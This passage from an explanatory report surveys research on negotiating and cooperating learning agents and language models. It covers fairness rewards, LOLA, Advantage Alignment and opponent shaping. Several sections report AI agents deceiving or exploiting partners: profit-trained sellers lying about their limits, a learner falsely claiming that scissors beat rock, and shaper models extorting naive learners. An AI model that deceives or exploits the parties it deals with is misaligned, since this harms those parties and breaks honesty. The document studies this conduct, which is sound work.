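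Developers can also penalise failed talks, as *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) does when training sellers. In the example at the start of this section, a penalty of 50 for no deal would cut the average reward for demanding 60 from 54 to 49, making the even split better. But an agent trained with such a large penalty may also accept bad offers.

### The Edinburgh study: who gains from information?

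In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) of the University of Edinburgh tested whether training agents for profit also makes them less honest. They began with models that had no special training in bargaining. In each round, a buyer and a seller each send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. If they have not traded after six rounds, both get nothing.

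Each agent has a reservation price, which is the most the buyer should pay or the least the seller should accept. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's reservation price is between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's is between $2.10 and $3.00. A price of $2.10 is always acceptable to both, so the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply and private information need not prevent any deals.

The study compares four conditions:

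- Full information: both agents know both limits.
- Buyer unaware: the seller knows both limits, but the buyer knows only the range for the seller's.
- Seller unaware: the buyer knows both limits, but the seller knows only the range for the buyer's.
- Both unaware: each agent knows its own limit and the range for the other's.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran 80 trials per condition for each of five models, using ten inexpensive goods. Each model played against a copy of itself. Almost all trials ended in a deal, and the table shows average shares of the surplus:

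| Model | Buyer's share with full information | Buyer's share when unaware | Seller's share when unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% |

With full information, the models came close to an even split, which is also Nash's solution here. When only one side knew both limits, the less informed side did better. This contradicts standard theory, in which the informed side can take most of the surplus by offering the other a deal only slightly better than its limit, though the theory assumes somewhat different bargaining rules.

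The opening offers help explain the reversal. An uninformed agent typically opened about a fifth of the way into the range of its opponent's possible limits, measured from the end that suited it best. For a buyer of rice, that means offering about $1.38 when the seller's average limit is $1.65. About two thirds of uninformed agents' opening offers were beyond the opponent's true limit, compared with 5–7% under full information. Uninformed agents then conceded more than usual but still finished ahead because their opening offers were so extreme, so ignorance worked a little like a commitment to a tough position.

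Informed agents, by contrast, made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more than they did under full information. Their messages were often misleading, but their knowledge did not get them a better price. In one trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a rice seller whose lowest acceptable price was $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price".

The reversal may not hold in other settings. The models played only against copies of themselves, and the price ranges never overlapped. Qwen3-8B, the older model the researchers used for their training experiments, did not show the reversal.

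### The Edinburgh study: training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer, as a seller, or as both. If v_B is the buyer's limit, v_S the seller's and p the price, the rewards for a deal were

buyer: (v_B − p)/(v_B − v_S)

seller: (p − v_S)/(v_B − v_S)

and no deal earned 0. The rewards did not depend on honesty. The model made 16 attempts at each negotiation, and the training program ranked these by reward and strengthened whatever the better attempts had in common. The researchers used two learning algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, and compared the trained and untrained models on the same negotiations.

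GPT-5.2 scored the agents' honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. An honesty score of 0 means the agent lied outright about its own limit, 1 means it made misleading claims, 2 means it withheld information without misleading, and 4 means it was helpful even against its own interest. A credulity score of 0 means the agent ignored or questioned everything the other side said, and 4 means it trusted everything completely.

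The next table shows the results of training one side at a time. Each trained agent was tested in the same condition it was trained in, where it knew both sides' limits. The price changes are fractions of the surplus, averaged over closed deals.

| Trained agent and algorithm | Change in price | Change in its honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
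| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

Training raised buyers' average profit by 0.34 to 0.37 of the surplus. Trained sellers earned more per deal, but their deal rate fell by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO. The direction of the price changes stayed the same for goods costing up to $10,000.

The CISPO seller pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. This was partly due to the untrained buyer, which must have bid above its own limit, because the price is never higher than the buyer's bid. A simple check on its bids would have prevented the loss.

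Credulity changed less consistently. Trained sellers became less credulous, while trained buyers became about 0.1 points more credulous when neither side knew the other's limit. The untrained buyer became 0.46 points more credulous against the GRPO seller but hardly changed against the CISPO seller.

In a separate experiment, one model learned both roles by playing against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour in most conditions, by as much as 0.22 of the surplus, although one might expect two equally trained sides to settle near the middle.

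The study does not isolate the cause, but two findings suggest an explanation. Untrained Qwen3-8B already settled above the midpoint price, and training improved its play as a seller two to three times as much as its play as a buyer. Trained sellers also relied more on high asking prices, while buyers relied more on messages. When the researchers removed all messages, the separately trained CISPO buyer lost nearly all of its advantage over the midpoint price, while the CISPO seller still got high prices but closed far fewer deals.

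Joint training also lowered total welfare. Every deal divides the whole surplus, so total welfare in this game is the fraction of negotiations that end in a deal. With CISPO and an uninformed seller, it fell from 0.900 to 0.831 when the trained model played both sides. The largest drop, 0.14, occurred when the trained model played only the seller. An agent that raises its demand bears only part of the loss from a failed deal, so training can favour demands that leave the pair worse off.

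### How reliable are the honesty scores?

The honesty scores depend on GPT-5.2's judgement, but the price results do not. Miceli-Barone and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 and GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to rescore 640 trials of the untrained models. GPT-5.2 had rated about 3% of sellers as outright liars, while Fable 5 gave that rating to 25% and GLM 5.2 to 13%. One of the researchers scored 20 trials without seeing the models' scores, and those scores matched Fable 5's 56% of the time and GPT-5.2's 27% of the time. These trials overstate the usual disagreement, because the researchers chose 15 of them for the differences between the judges' scores.

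The direction of the changes is more reliable than their size. Average honesty ratings from GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 put 16 experiments in almost the same order, and both sets of ratings showed that training for profit made agents less honest. The two models' ratings of credulity were less consistent with each other.

The judge may also have sometimes treated a greedy price as a lie, a problem that adding a second judge does not remove. In one example, an untrained seller with a limit of $4.52 offered salt for $5.50, mentioned "a fair price", and received an honesty score of 2. After training, a seller with the same limit asked for $7.00, mentioned "a fair price that benefits both parties", and scored 0, although its opening message did not mention its limit. Some of the measured fall in honesty could therefore reflect greedier offers rather than more lying.

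### Adding fairness to the reward

Developers can also give an agent a reason to care about its partner's payoff. In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for people who dislike unequal outcomes. For N people with payoffs r₁ to r_N, person i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where each sum covers everyone else. The number α measures how much a person minds being behind, which we can loosely call envy. The number β measures how much the person minds being ahead, or guilt.

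Suppose two people divide 100, with α = 1 and β = 0.6 for both. Someone who keeps 80 is 60 ahead and gets a utility of 80 − 0.6 × 60 = 44. An even split gives 50, so the guilt term makes it more attractive than keeping 80. An even split is better than keeping more whenever β is above ½. The person left with 20 would get a utility of 20 − 60 = −40 and would prefer no deal, which gives both people 0. With these values, a person rejects any share below about 33.

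In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used this idea to train small learning agents at DeepMind. Groups of five played two video games in which they earned 1 point for each apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, so picking too many destroys the supply. In both games, agents could also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

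The researchers adapted the formula to compare running totals of recent rewards, which all the agents could see. Purely selfish agents failed to cooperate in either game. In Cleanup, envy did not help, but groups with the guilt term did much better, typically with two agents doing most of the cleaning. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining those who took too many.

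Those fines also wasted a lot of the group's reward. An envious agent finds punishment worthwhile in itself, because giving up 1 to fine someone 50 narrows the gap by 49. It can therefore make credible threats that would be empty from a selfish agent, and it may carry them out often.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) still uses these agents as a baseline, along with agents that each receive the group's average reward.

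The weight given to fairness in the reward can determine how evenly agents divide a resource. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) trained small agents to propose and accept divisions of a resource, with a separate reward for fair ones. When the fairness reward had a weight of 0.2, proposers made low offers and responders accepted them. At 0.5, both sides earned the same.

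### Fairness and welfare rewards for language models

Several recent projects have trained language models on rewards that count more than the model's own profit, though few involve hard bargaining between rivals. *GTAlign* (2025) treats an assistant and its user as two players, each with a welfare score. It compares rewards based on the user's score, the assistant's score, a weighted sum of the two, and their product in the form of a Cobb-Douglas function. The product gave the highest social welfare, with an average improvement of 7.2% across tasks.

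Multiplying the two sides' scores favours balanced outcomes, much as Nash's rule does. Scores of 9 and 1 have the same sum as 5 and 5, but their product is 9 rather than 25. A model that maximises the sum can neglect one side if the other gains enough, whereas the product is zero if either side gets nothing.

In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), a language model plays pairs of personas that try to agree on an answer. The model earns a reward for the collective quality of the answer and nothing if the personas fail to agree. During training, the average number of rounds to reach agreement fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. The setup does not test how the model would treat an opponent that profits from its losses.

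*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples instead of training it with a reward. The examples were choices that a purely self-interested player, or a morally motivated one, would make in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Selfish partners can exploit fair-minded agents

A fair-minded agent may do well with others like itself and badly with a selfish one. Suppose a fair-minded agent and a selfish one take turns proposing how to divide 100. The fair-minded agent has β = 0.6, so it offers an even split. If its α is 0.2, it also accepts 20 when the selfish agent proposes to keep 80. After one turn each, the selfish agent has 130 and the fair-minded agent has 70.

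More envy would protect the fair-minded agent. With α = 1, it rejects anything below about 33, so a selfish agent that knows this will offer 34. The totals are then 116 for the selfish agent and 84 for the fair-minded one. But if the selfish agent doesn't know this and offers 20, the deal fails and both lose.

Hughes and colleagues found the same weakness in their guilty agents, which sustained cooperation only when they made up most of the group. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes similar findings for language models, where ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but may make a model easier for selfish agents to exploit.

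Some models may start out vulnerable to exploitation. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated envy (α) at about 0.45 and guilt (β) at about 0.54 for Google's Gemma, while people usually have more envy than guilt. Gemma proposed generous splits and accepted any positive offer.

### Someone has to choose the measure

The Fehr-Schmidt formula subtracts one party's payoff from the other's, so its result depends on the units used for each party's payoffs. In the concert game, hearing Bach together is worth 4 to the Bach lover and 1 to the Stravinsky lover, while hearing Stravinsky together is worth 2 to each. If the Bach lover's agent has β = 0.8, Bach gives it a utility of 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 1.6, so it prefers Stravinsky. Doubling the Stravinsky lover's numbers changes nothing about that person's preferences, but Bach then gives the agent 4 − 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 and Stravinsky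 gives it at most 2, so it switches to Bach.

Even with agreed units, there would be several standards of fairness to choose from. Hua and colleagues use two in one project. In games about dividing items, they treat a deal as fair if it is efficient and neither player would prefer the other's share. In job negotiations, they use the egalitarian choice. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) has models allocate tasks and scores efficiency and equality separately. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports that deals between deployed models can also do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

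Standards that each sound reasonable can conflict. In *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, Singh (2026) wanted each party to get at least a proportional share, and found that Nash's rule often fell well short of that requirement. A system designed to meet it came much closer, but reduced total welfare by up to 3%.

Training can instil different standards without showing which one is right. *MoralReason* (2025) used the same reinforcement-learning method to train some models to make utilitarian choices and others to follow moral rules. On new dilemmas, the utilitarian models scored 0.96 for agreement with their intended framework, and the rule-following models scored 0.66.

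Whichever standard developers choose, they also need to know the other party's payoffs. A training program can supply the true numbers, as it did for the apple-picking agents, but in a real negotiation the other party may keep them private or misreport them.

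## Can agents learn to cooperate without being exploited?

An agent can protect itself from selfish partners by making its generosity depend on how they behave. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which works in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

With the payoffs given earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. Suppose a partner cooperates with probability p if the player cooperated in the last round, and with probability q if the player defected. Cooperating now raises the partner's chance of cooperating next round by p − q, which adds 2(p − q) to the player's expected payoff in that round. If the next round matters about as much as this one, cooperating is better whenever this gain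 exceeds the 1 lost now, which means p − q must be above ½. Against tit-for-tat, p − q is 1, so cooperating is better. It is 0 against a partner who always cooperates or always defects, so defecting is better.

This helps explain why naive training tends to end in mutual defection. Agents that start with random policies hardly respond to each other, so p − q is close to 0 and each learns to defect. Neither is trained to account for how becoming more responsive could teach the other to cooperate.

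### LOLA: learning while the other side learns

Opponent shaping is training that accounts for how an agent's actions change what other agents learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) introduced the idea with a method called LOLA.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents, meaning the numbers that determine their policies. Let V₁ and V₂ be the total rewards that the agents can expect, with later rewards counting slightly less. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ fastest, treating θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take a naive learning step Δθ₂, and adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). The partner's step depends on θ₁, so the agent can influence it. The resulting change in θ₁ is

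δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where δ and η set the sizes of the two agents' steps, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂.

The term δ∇₁V₁ is the naive update. In the rest of the formula, ∇₂V₁ measures how the partner's policy affects the agent's reward, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's policy changes the direction in which the partner learns. Multiplying them favours policies that teach the partner to behave in ways that benefit the agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent benefits when its partner learns to cooperate, and the partner learns this faster when p is high and q is low. The update therefore pushes the agent towards tit-for-tat.

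Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of small agents 50 times with each method. Some agents calculated the rates of change exactly, while others estimated them from sampled games. Each agent scores −1 per round when both cooperate and −2 when both defect.

| Training of both agents | Average reward per round | Play consistent with tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | −1.98 | 20.8% |
| LOLA, exact | −1.06 | 81.0% |
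| Naive, sampled | −1.98 | 20.0% |
| LOLA, sampled | −1.17 | 66.4% |

The researchers had not programmed tit-for-tat into the agents, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes their surprise when it appeared.

One weakness of LOLA is that it normally needs the partner's parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates them from the partner's behaviour. In the test game, agents collect coloured coins and cooperate by leaving coins of the other's colour alone. About 80% of the coins that standard LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, compared with about 60% for agents that had to estimate the parameters.

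LOLA also assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to the other's attempts to shape it.

LOLA is hard to apply to language models mainly because it needs so much computation. The term ∇₁∇₂V₂ has an entry for every pair of parameters, one from each agent. Foerster and colleagues' simplest agents had five parameters each, so the term had 25 entries. For two models with 7 billion parameters each, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) therefore rules out LOLA and adapts a method that needs less computation.

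### Advantage Alignment, term by term

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) developed that method, Advantage Alignment, for small agents. It builds on *LOQA* (2024), which also avoids simulating the partner's learning step.

An action's advantage is the total reward an agent can expect after taking it, minus what the agent expects on average in the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage in round t, A₁(t), with

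A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ × [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k)] × A₂(t),

where the sum covers every earlier round k.

- A₁(t) is the agent's own advantage in the current round.
- A₂(t) is the partner's advantage in the current round, which is positive if things are going better than usual for the partner.
- The sum in brackets is the agent's record so far. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so recent rounds count more.
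- β sets the strength of the added term. If it is 0, the formula reduces to naive training.

Duque and colleagues derive this by assuming that each agent learns to maximise its own expected reward and is more likely to choose an action when it expects more reward from it. Suppose round k went well for the agent, so that A₁(k) is positive. The agent would like its partner to repeat the move the partner made in that round. The partner is more likely to do so if the move also pays off for it, and the agent can make that happen by helping the partner in a later round t. The value of that help is proportional to A₁(k) × A₂(t), discounted for the delay. Adding this up over all earlier rounds gives the extra term. If round k went badly for the agent, A₁(k) is negative, and the agent has a reason to withhold help or do harm instead.

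The sign of the extra term therefore depends on two things:

| Agent's record so far | Action helps the partner | Action harms the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Good | More likely | Less likely |
| Bad | Less likely | More likely |

For example, suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the agent's advantages were +2 in the last round and +1 in the round before, their discounted sum is 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.61. The adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 2.61 × 2, or about 3.7, so training makes cooperation more likely even though the agent's own advantage is negative. If the past advantages were −2 and −1 instead, the adjusted advantage would be about −5.7, and training would make cooperation less likely.

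The method requires both agents' advantages but not a matrix of parameter pairs. Duque and colleagues proved, under a simplifying assumption, that LOLA's update contains a similar product of the two agents' advantages.

Their small agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They also did well in a seven-player game much like Harvest, the apple-picking game described earlier, where five copies of the agent played with two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a strong selfish agent scores 1, the best of ten training runs scored 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best alternative.

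*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula for larger groups that multiplies the agent's record by each other agent's advantage and sums the results. But the record does not distinguish between partners, so harm from one can give the agent a reason to withhold help from all of them.

### Three games for language models

Piche and colleagues tested whether language models would behave like small agents. Models learn from human writing and usually start out fairly cooperative, so they might have resisted the drift towards defection. The researchers used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds.

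The first was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the other got 0. The instructions labeled the actions A and B and did not name the game, so that the models could not just recall a known strategy.

In Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each agent values every item of a given type at either 1 or 10 points, and both can see all the values. The agents value at least one type differently, but the whole collection is worth the same to both. They simultaneously state how many of each item they want. If their requests for a type add up to more than ten, they receive shares of it in proportion to their requests.

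Suppose two agents are dividing ten hats, each worth 10 points to the first agent and 1 point to the second. If both ask for all ten, each gets five, and they score 50 and 5. If the second agent asks for none, they score 100 and 0, which almost doubles the total. The second agent loses 5 points on the hats but can gain more than that if the first agent asks for none of the items the second values more. But in any single round, each agent does best by asking for everything.

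Trust-and-Split replaces these items with ten coins and adds conversation. Each agent privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the agent with the winning hand values the coins more. The agents send messages and then state how many coins they want. Their combined payoff is highest if they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more. An agent can gain by lying about its hand, but the agents see each other's hands before the next round, so its partner can respond to the lie in later rounds.

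### How naive training made the models greedy

Piche and colleagues trained several small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, released in 2024 and 2025, to maximise their own rewards. Every model became greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models cooperated more at first, then gradually less. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy agents would before becoming greedy. The Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and became greedy without this improvement.

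In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to ask for all of every item, including those worth little to them. In Trust-and-Split, they described their hands honestly, but this did not prevent waste because both then demanded all the coins.

Rewarding each agent for the sum of both agents' rewards solved this problem but left the agents open to exploitation. In Trust-and-Split, two agents trained this way earned 49.9 points each when they played together. When one played with a selfish agent, it earned only 17.5 points, while the selfish agent earned 50.6. Exploitation was very wasteful because, compared with mutual cooperation, the selfish agent gained only 0.7 points while its partner lost 32.4.

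### What Advantage Alignment changed

To adapt Advantage Alignment to language models, Piche and colleagues needed to estimate advantages with little compute. They ran several games from the same random starting conditions and compared each agent's reward with its average in the other games. About half the time, an agent trained with an earlier version of itself, so that it would not adapt only to its latest version. Agents trained with β = 0 still did not learn to cooperate, so this variety was not enough on its own.

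In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the resulting agents played tit-for-tat. They cooperated with each other and with agents that always cooperated, and lost only slightly to agents that always defected, mainly because they cooperated in the first round.

In Split No-Comm, the trained agents earned 109.8 points each when they played each other, while two agents that always defected earned 82.5 each. Perfect cooperation would earn 127.5 each, so the trained agents reached about 86% of the maximum. This percentage slightly overstates how well they cooperated, since two agents that always defect already earn 65% of the maximum. The trained agents captured about 61% of the possible gain from cooperating. They were also less forgiving in this game, where one defection could lead an agent to keep defecting.

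In Trust-and-Split, the agents cooperated with each other and with the agents trained on summed rewards, but almost always defected against selfish ones. In one game, the partner demanded all the coins despite having the losing hand. The trained agent did the same in the next round, then went back to cooperating once the partner did.

### Can a new learner exploit them?

An agent that does well with familiar partners may still have weaknesses that a determined opponent can find. Piche and colleagues tested for such weaknesses in Trust-and-Split by training a new, naive learner against a fixed partner.

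When paired with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model that OpenAI released in 2025, the learner found a way to exploit it. The learner sometimes lied about the rules, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock, and then asked for most of the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and used its reasoning for arithmetic instead of checking for deception. In a single training run against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, also from 2025, another learner began to exploit its partner after about 150 steps.

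The learner could not do this to an agent trained with Advantage Alignment. That agent responded to greed with greed, so the learner could earn more only by cooperating, and it learned to do so. The agent's policy was fixed during the test, so what it had already learned was enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

The test shows that a model can be skilled in general and still be vulnerable to a partner that has trained against it. It does not show that GPT-OSS-120B could not have protected itself, because the model was running with low reasoning effort and had no training in this game, whereas the aligned agent had practised it extensively. Newer models might also detect the lie.

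### How reliable is the method?

Advantage Alignment does not always work. In Trust-and-Split, two of eight training runs produced agents that always defected, even though the runs differed only in random starting conditions. In Split No-Comm, agents also remained greedy in two of eight runs. Piche and colleagues traced the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used to generate text and those used in training. The models' language then deteriorated, and their output often failed to follow the required format. Training also diverged with Olmo, another open model.

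The strength of the added term, β, also matters. If β is too small, agents become greedy, as they do under naive training. If it is too large, they can learn to do badly on purpose, because a negative record multiplied by a negative advantage for the partner is positive. The researchers chose a different β for each game, from 0.5 for the Prisoner's Dilemma to 2 for Trust-and-Split.

Independent evidence is less encouraging. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce earlier methods before comparing them in a tournament for small agents. Neither Advantage Alignment nor LOQA passed the checks, so the researchers left both out. This suggests that the method may be hard to use reliably, though it does not contradict the results with language models, which come from a different implementation.

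Advantage Alignment also needs the other agent's rewards during training, but not afterwards. These are easy to get when one developer trains both sides in a simulated game, but rival firms may not want to share them.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, avoid this requirement by having a small agent predict how its partner will respond to an action, then estimate how good the result would be for itself if their roles were reversed. Adding this estimate to the agent's own expected reward favours cooperation, and subtracting it favours defection.

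An agent that only added the estimate was easy to exploit. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gave each player a reward of 3, it earned 0.7 per round against a standard selfish learner, which earned 3.7. Morri and colleagues then let the agent switch to defection for a while when its partner's behaviour fell too far short of what it expected from a cooperator. With this change, the selfish learner learned to cooperate, and the pair together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with only 2 for two selfish learners.

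The approach also worked when the partners' payoffs differed in size, as long as both ranked the game's outcomes the same way. In a real negotiation, the other party may want quite different things, and an agent that imagines itself in their place could misjudge what would help them. Morri and colleagues also limited their method to two players, partly because it is then clear who defected and whom to punish.

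### Is resisting exploitation the same as being fair?

An agent that learns to cooperate because its partners retaliate has less reason to treat a partner well if that partner never retaliates. In Split No-Comm, Piche and colleagues' agents earned 134 points against agents that always cooperated, and left them with 102.7. Perfect cooperation would have given each side 127.5, so the trained agents gained 6.5 points by being greedier, while their partners lost almost 25. The trained agents were still far from completely selfish, since an agent that always demanded everything would have earned about 142 and left its partner with 68.

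LOLA shows a milder version of the same pattern. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 per round and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners paired together, which earned −1.99 each, but the LOLA agent got about 60% of the combined improvement.

Lee and colleagues found a more extreme case. They trained a small neural network to update an agent's policy in ways that maximize the agent's total reward over many games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents using this update rule learned to cooperate in 99.8% of the final rounds. But an agent using the same rule learned to exploit a naive learner. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the trained agent in only 16.4%. This means that in at least three quarters of those rounds, the naive learner got nothing while its partner got the highest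 payoff. A developer who tested the agent only against copies of itself would not have seen this exploitation.

The Advantage Alignment formula compares an agent's results with what that agent normally gets, not with a fair share. An agent that usually receives 70 out of 100 would therefore treat an even split as a bad result, and training would encourage it to withhold help. Duque and colleagues also proved that the extra term disappears if the agents are already in a Nash equilibrium. This keeps training stable but also means the term will not move agents from an unfair equilibrium to a fairer one.

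These games test fairness only in a limited way. In Split No-Comm, giving each item to whoever values it more produces both the highest total reward and equal rewards, so a utilitarian and an egalitarian would recommend the same policy. They would recommend different policies in the asymmetric concert game, where Stastny and colleagues found that separately trained LOLA agents can fail to agree. Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split also divide the items automatically, whatever the agents ask for, which removes the main danger of hard bargaining, that one agent walks away and both get nothing.

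Morri and colleagues did measure how evenly their agents shared the rewards. For agents with rewards r₁ and r₂, their equality score is

E = 1 − |r₁ − r₂|/(r₁ + r₂),

which is 1 if both earn the same and 0 if one gets everything. They used it in a small version of Cleanup, the river-cleaning game from Hughes and colleagues' experiments. Agents trained to maximise their combined reward collected many apples but divided them very unequally, while agents trained with Morri and colleagues' method achieved both a higher total and near-equal rewards.

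Tit-for-tat comes closer to fairness because it never outscores its opponent. Lee and colleagues note that it still won Axelrod's computer tournaments on total score. Extortionate strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also make cooperation the other player's best reply, but they keep a larger share of the gains.

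## Can mutual extortion produce cooperation?

When two learning agents both try to extort each other, they can push each other towards full cooperation and an equal split, at least in simple games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even though extortion looks like the opposite of fair bargaining.

### How one player can enforce an unequal split

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player X can force the two players' long-run average scores to satisfy

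s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P),

whatever the other player, Y, does. P is the payoff from mutual defection. The extortion factor χ sets how many times larger X's gain over that payoff is than Y's. X needs to remember only the previous round, and a longer memory does not help Y escape.

In their example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The table shows a strategy for X that enforces χ = 3. The middle column shows X's gain minus three times Y's gain, both measured from the mutual-defection payoff of 1.

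| Last round | X's gain − 3 × Y's gain | X's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

X calculates its probability of cooperating by starting from 1 if it just cooperated, or 0 if it just defected, and adding the middle number divided by 26. X therefore cooperates less often after getting less than its intended share, and more often after getting more than that share.

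This rule works because X switches from defecting to cooperating about as often as it switches back, so over a long game the changes in its cooperation average zero. Each expected change is 1/26 of the number in the middle column, so that column must also average zero, which is the equation above with χ = 3. Press and Dyson call these zero-determinant strategies because their own proof uses matrix determinants.

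If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. X then averages about 3.73 per round and Y about 1.91, which is 2.73 and 0.91 more than they would get from mutual defection. If Y always defects, X soon stops cooperating and both get 1. Y does best by always cooperating, although it would get 3 if X always cooperated too. Together they earn about 5.64 per round, slightly less than the 6 they would earn if both always cooperated.

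X cannot gain much by raising χ indefinitely. As χ grows, X's best score approaches 4.33, but Y's score falls towards 1, which leaves Y almost no reason to cooperate. At χ = 1, X and Y score equally, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce this.

Press and Dyson simulated a Y that repeatedly made small changes to raise its own score, while X enforced χ = 5. In all ten runs that they plotted, X reached its maximum score of 3.94, leaving Y with 1.59. If Y realised that X might change its strategy, Y could instead refuse to cooperate and hope for a better offer, as in the Ultimatum Game. But if X's strategy is fixed, refusing only lowers Y's score.

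### Learning agents that discovered extortion

Ten years after Press and Dyson derived their strategies mathematically, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, trained an agent that found similar ones by trial and error. Their method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's whole learning process as one long game. The opponent updates its policy after each episode, and M-FOS then chooses its own next policy. Training rewards M-FOS for its total score over 100 updates, so it can accept a poor result now if that leads the opponent to learn a policy that benefits M-FOS later. Unlike LOLA, it does not need to know the opponent's learning rule.

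M-FOS played against a naive learner with a five-parameter policy. In a game where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14. The learner would have scored higher by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between extortion and outright defection. A zero-determinant extortion strategy could not push the learner's score that low, but M-FOS also exploited how slowly the learner updated its policy.

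Lu and colleagues removed this advantage by letting the opponent see M-FOS's next policy and calculate a near-perfect reply. M-FOS then learned something close to zero-determinant extortion and averaged −0.71. It also beat LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but only with one of the two training algorithms the researchers tried. With the other, the scores were almost equal, at −1.03 and −1.02.

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) simplified M-FOS into a single network called SHAPER, which keeps its memory from one episode to the next. Against naive learners in a finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, SHAPER's average payoff was −0.1 and its opponents' was −2.8.

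In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) then showed that language models can do this to each other. They trained two copies of Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter Google model from 2024. The naive copy updated after every 20-round episode, while the shaper, trained with a method called ShapeLLM, updated only after five episodes. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes. It first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it again. By the end, the shaper averaged 3.96 and its opponent 0.10.

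| Method | Who was exploited | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
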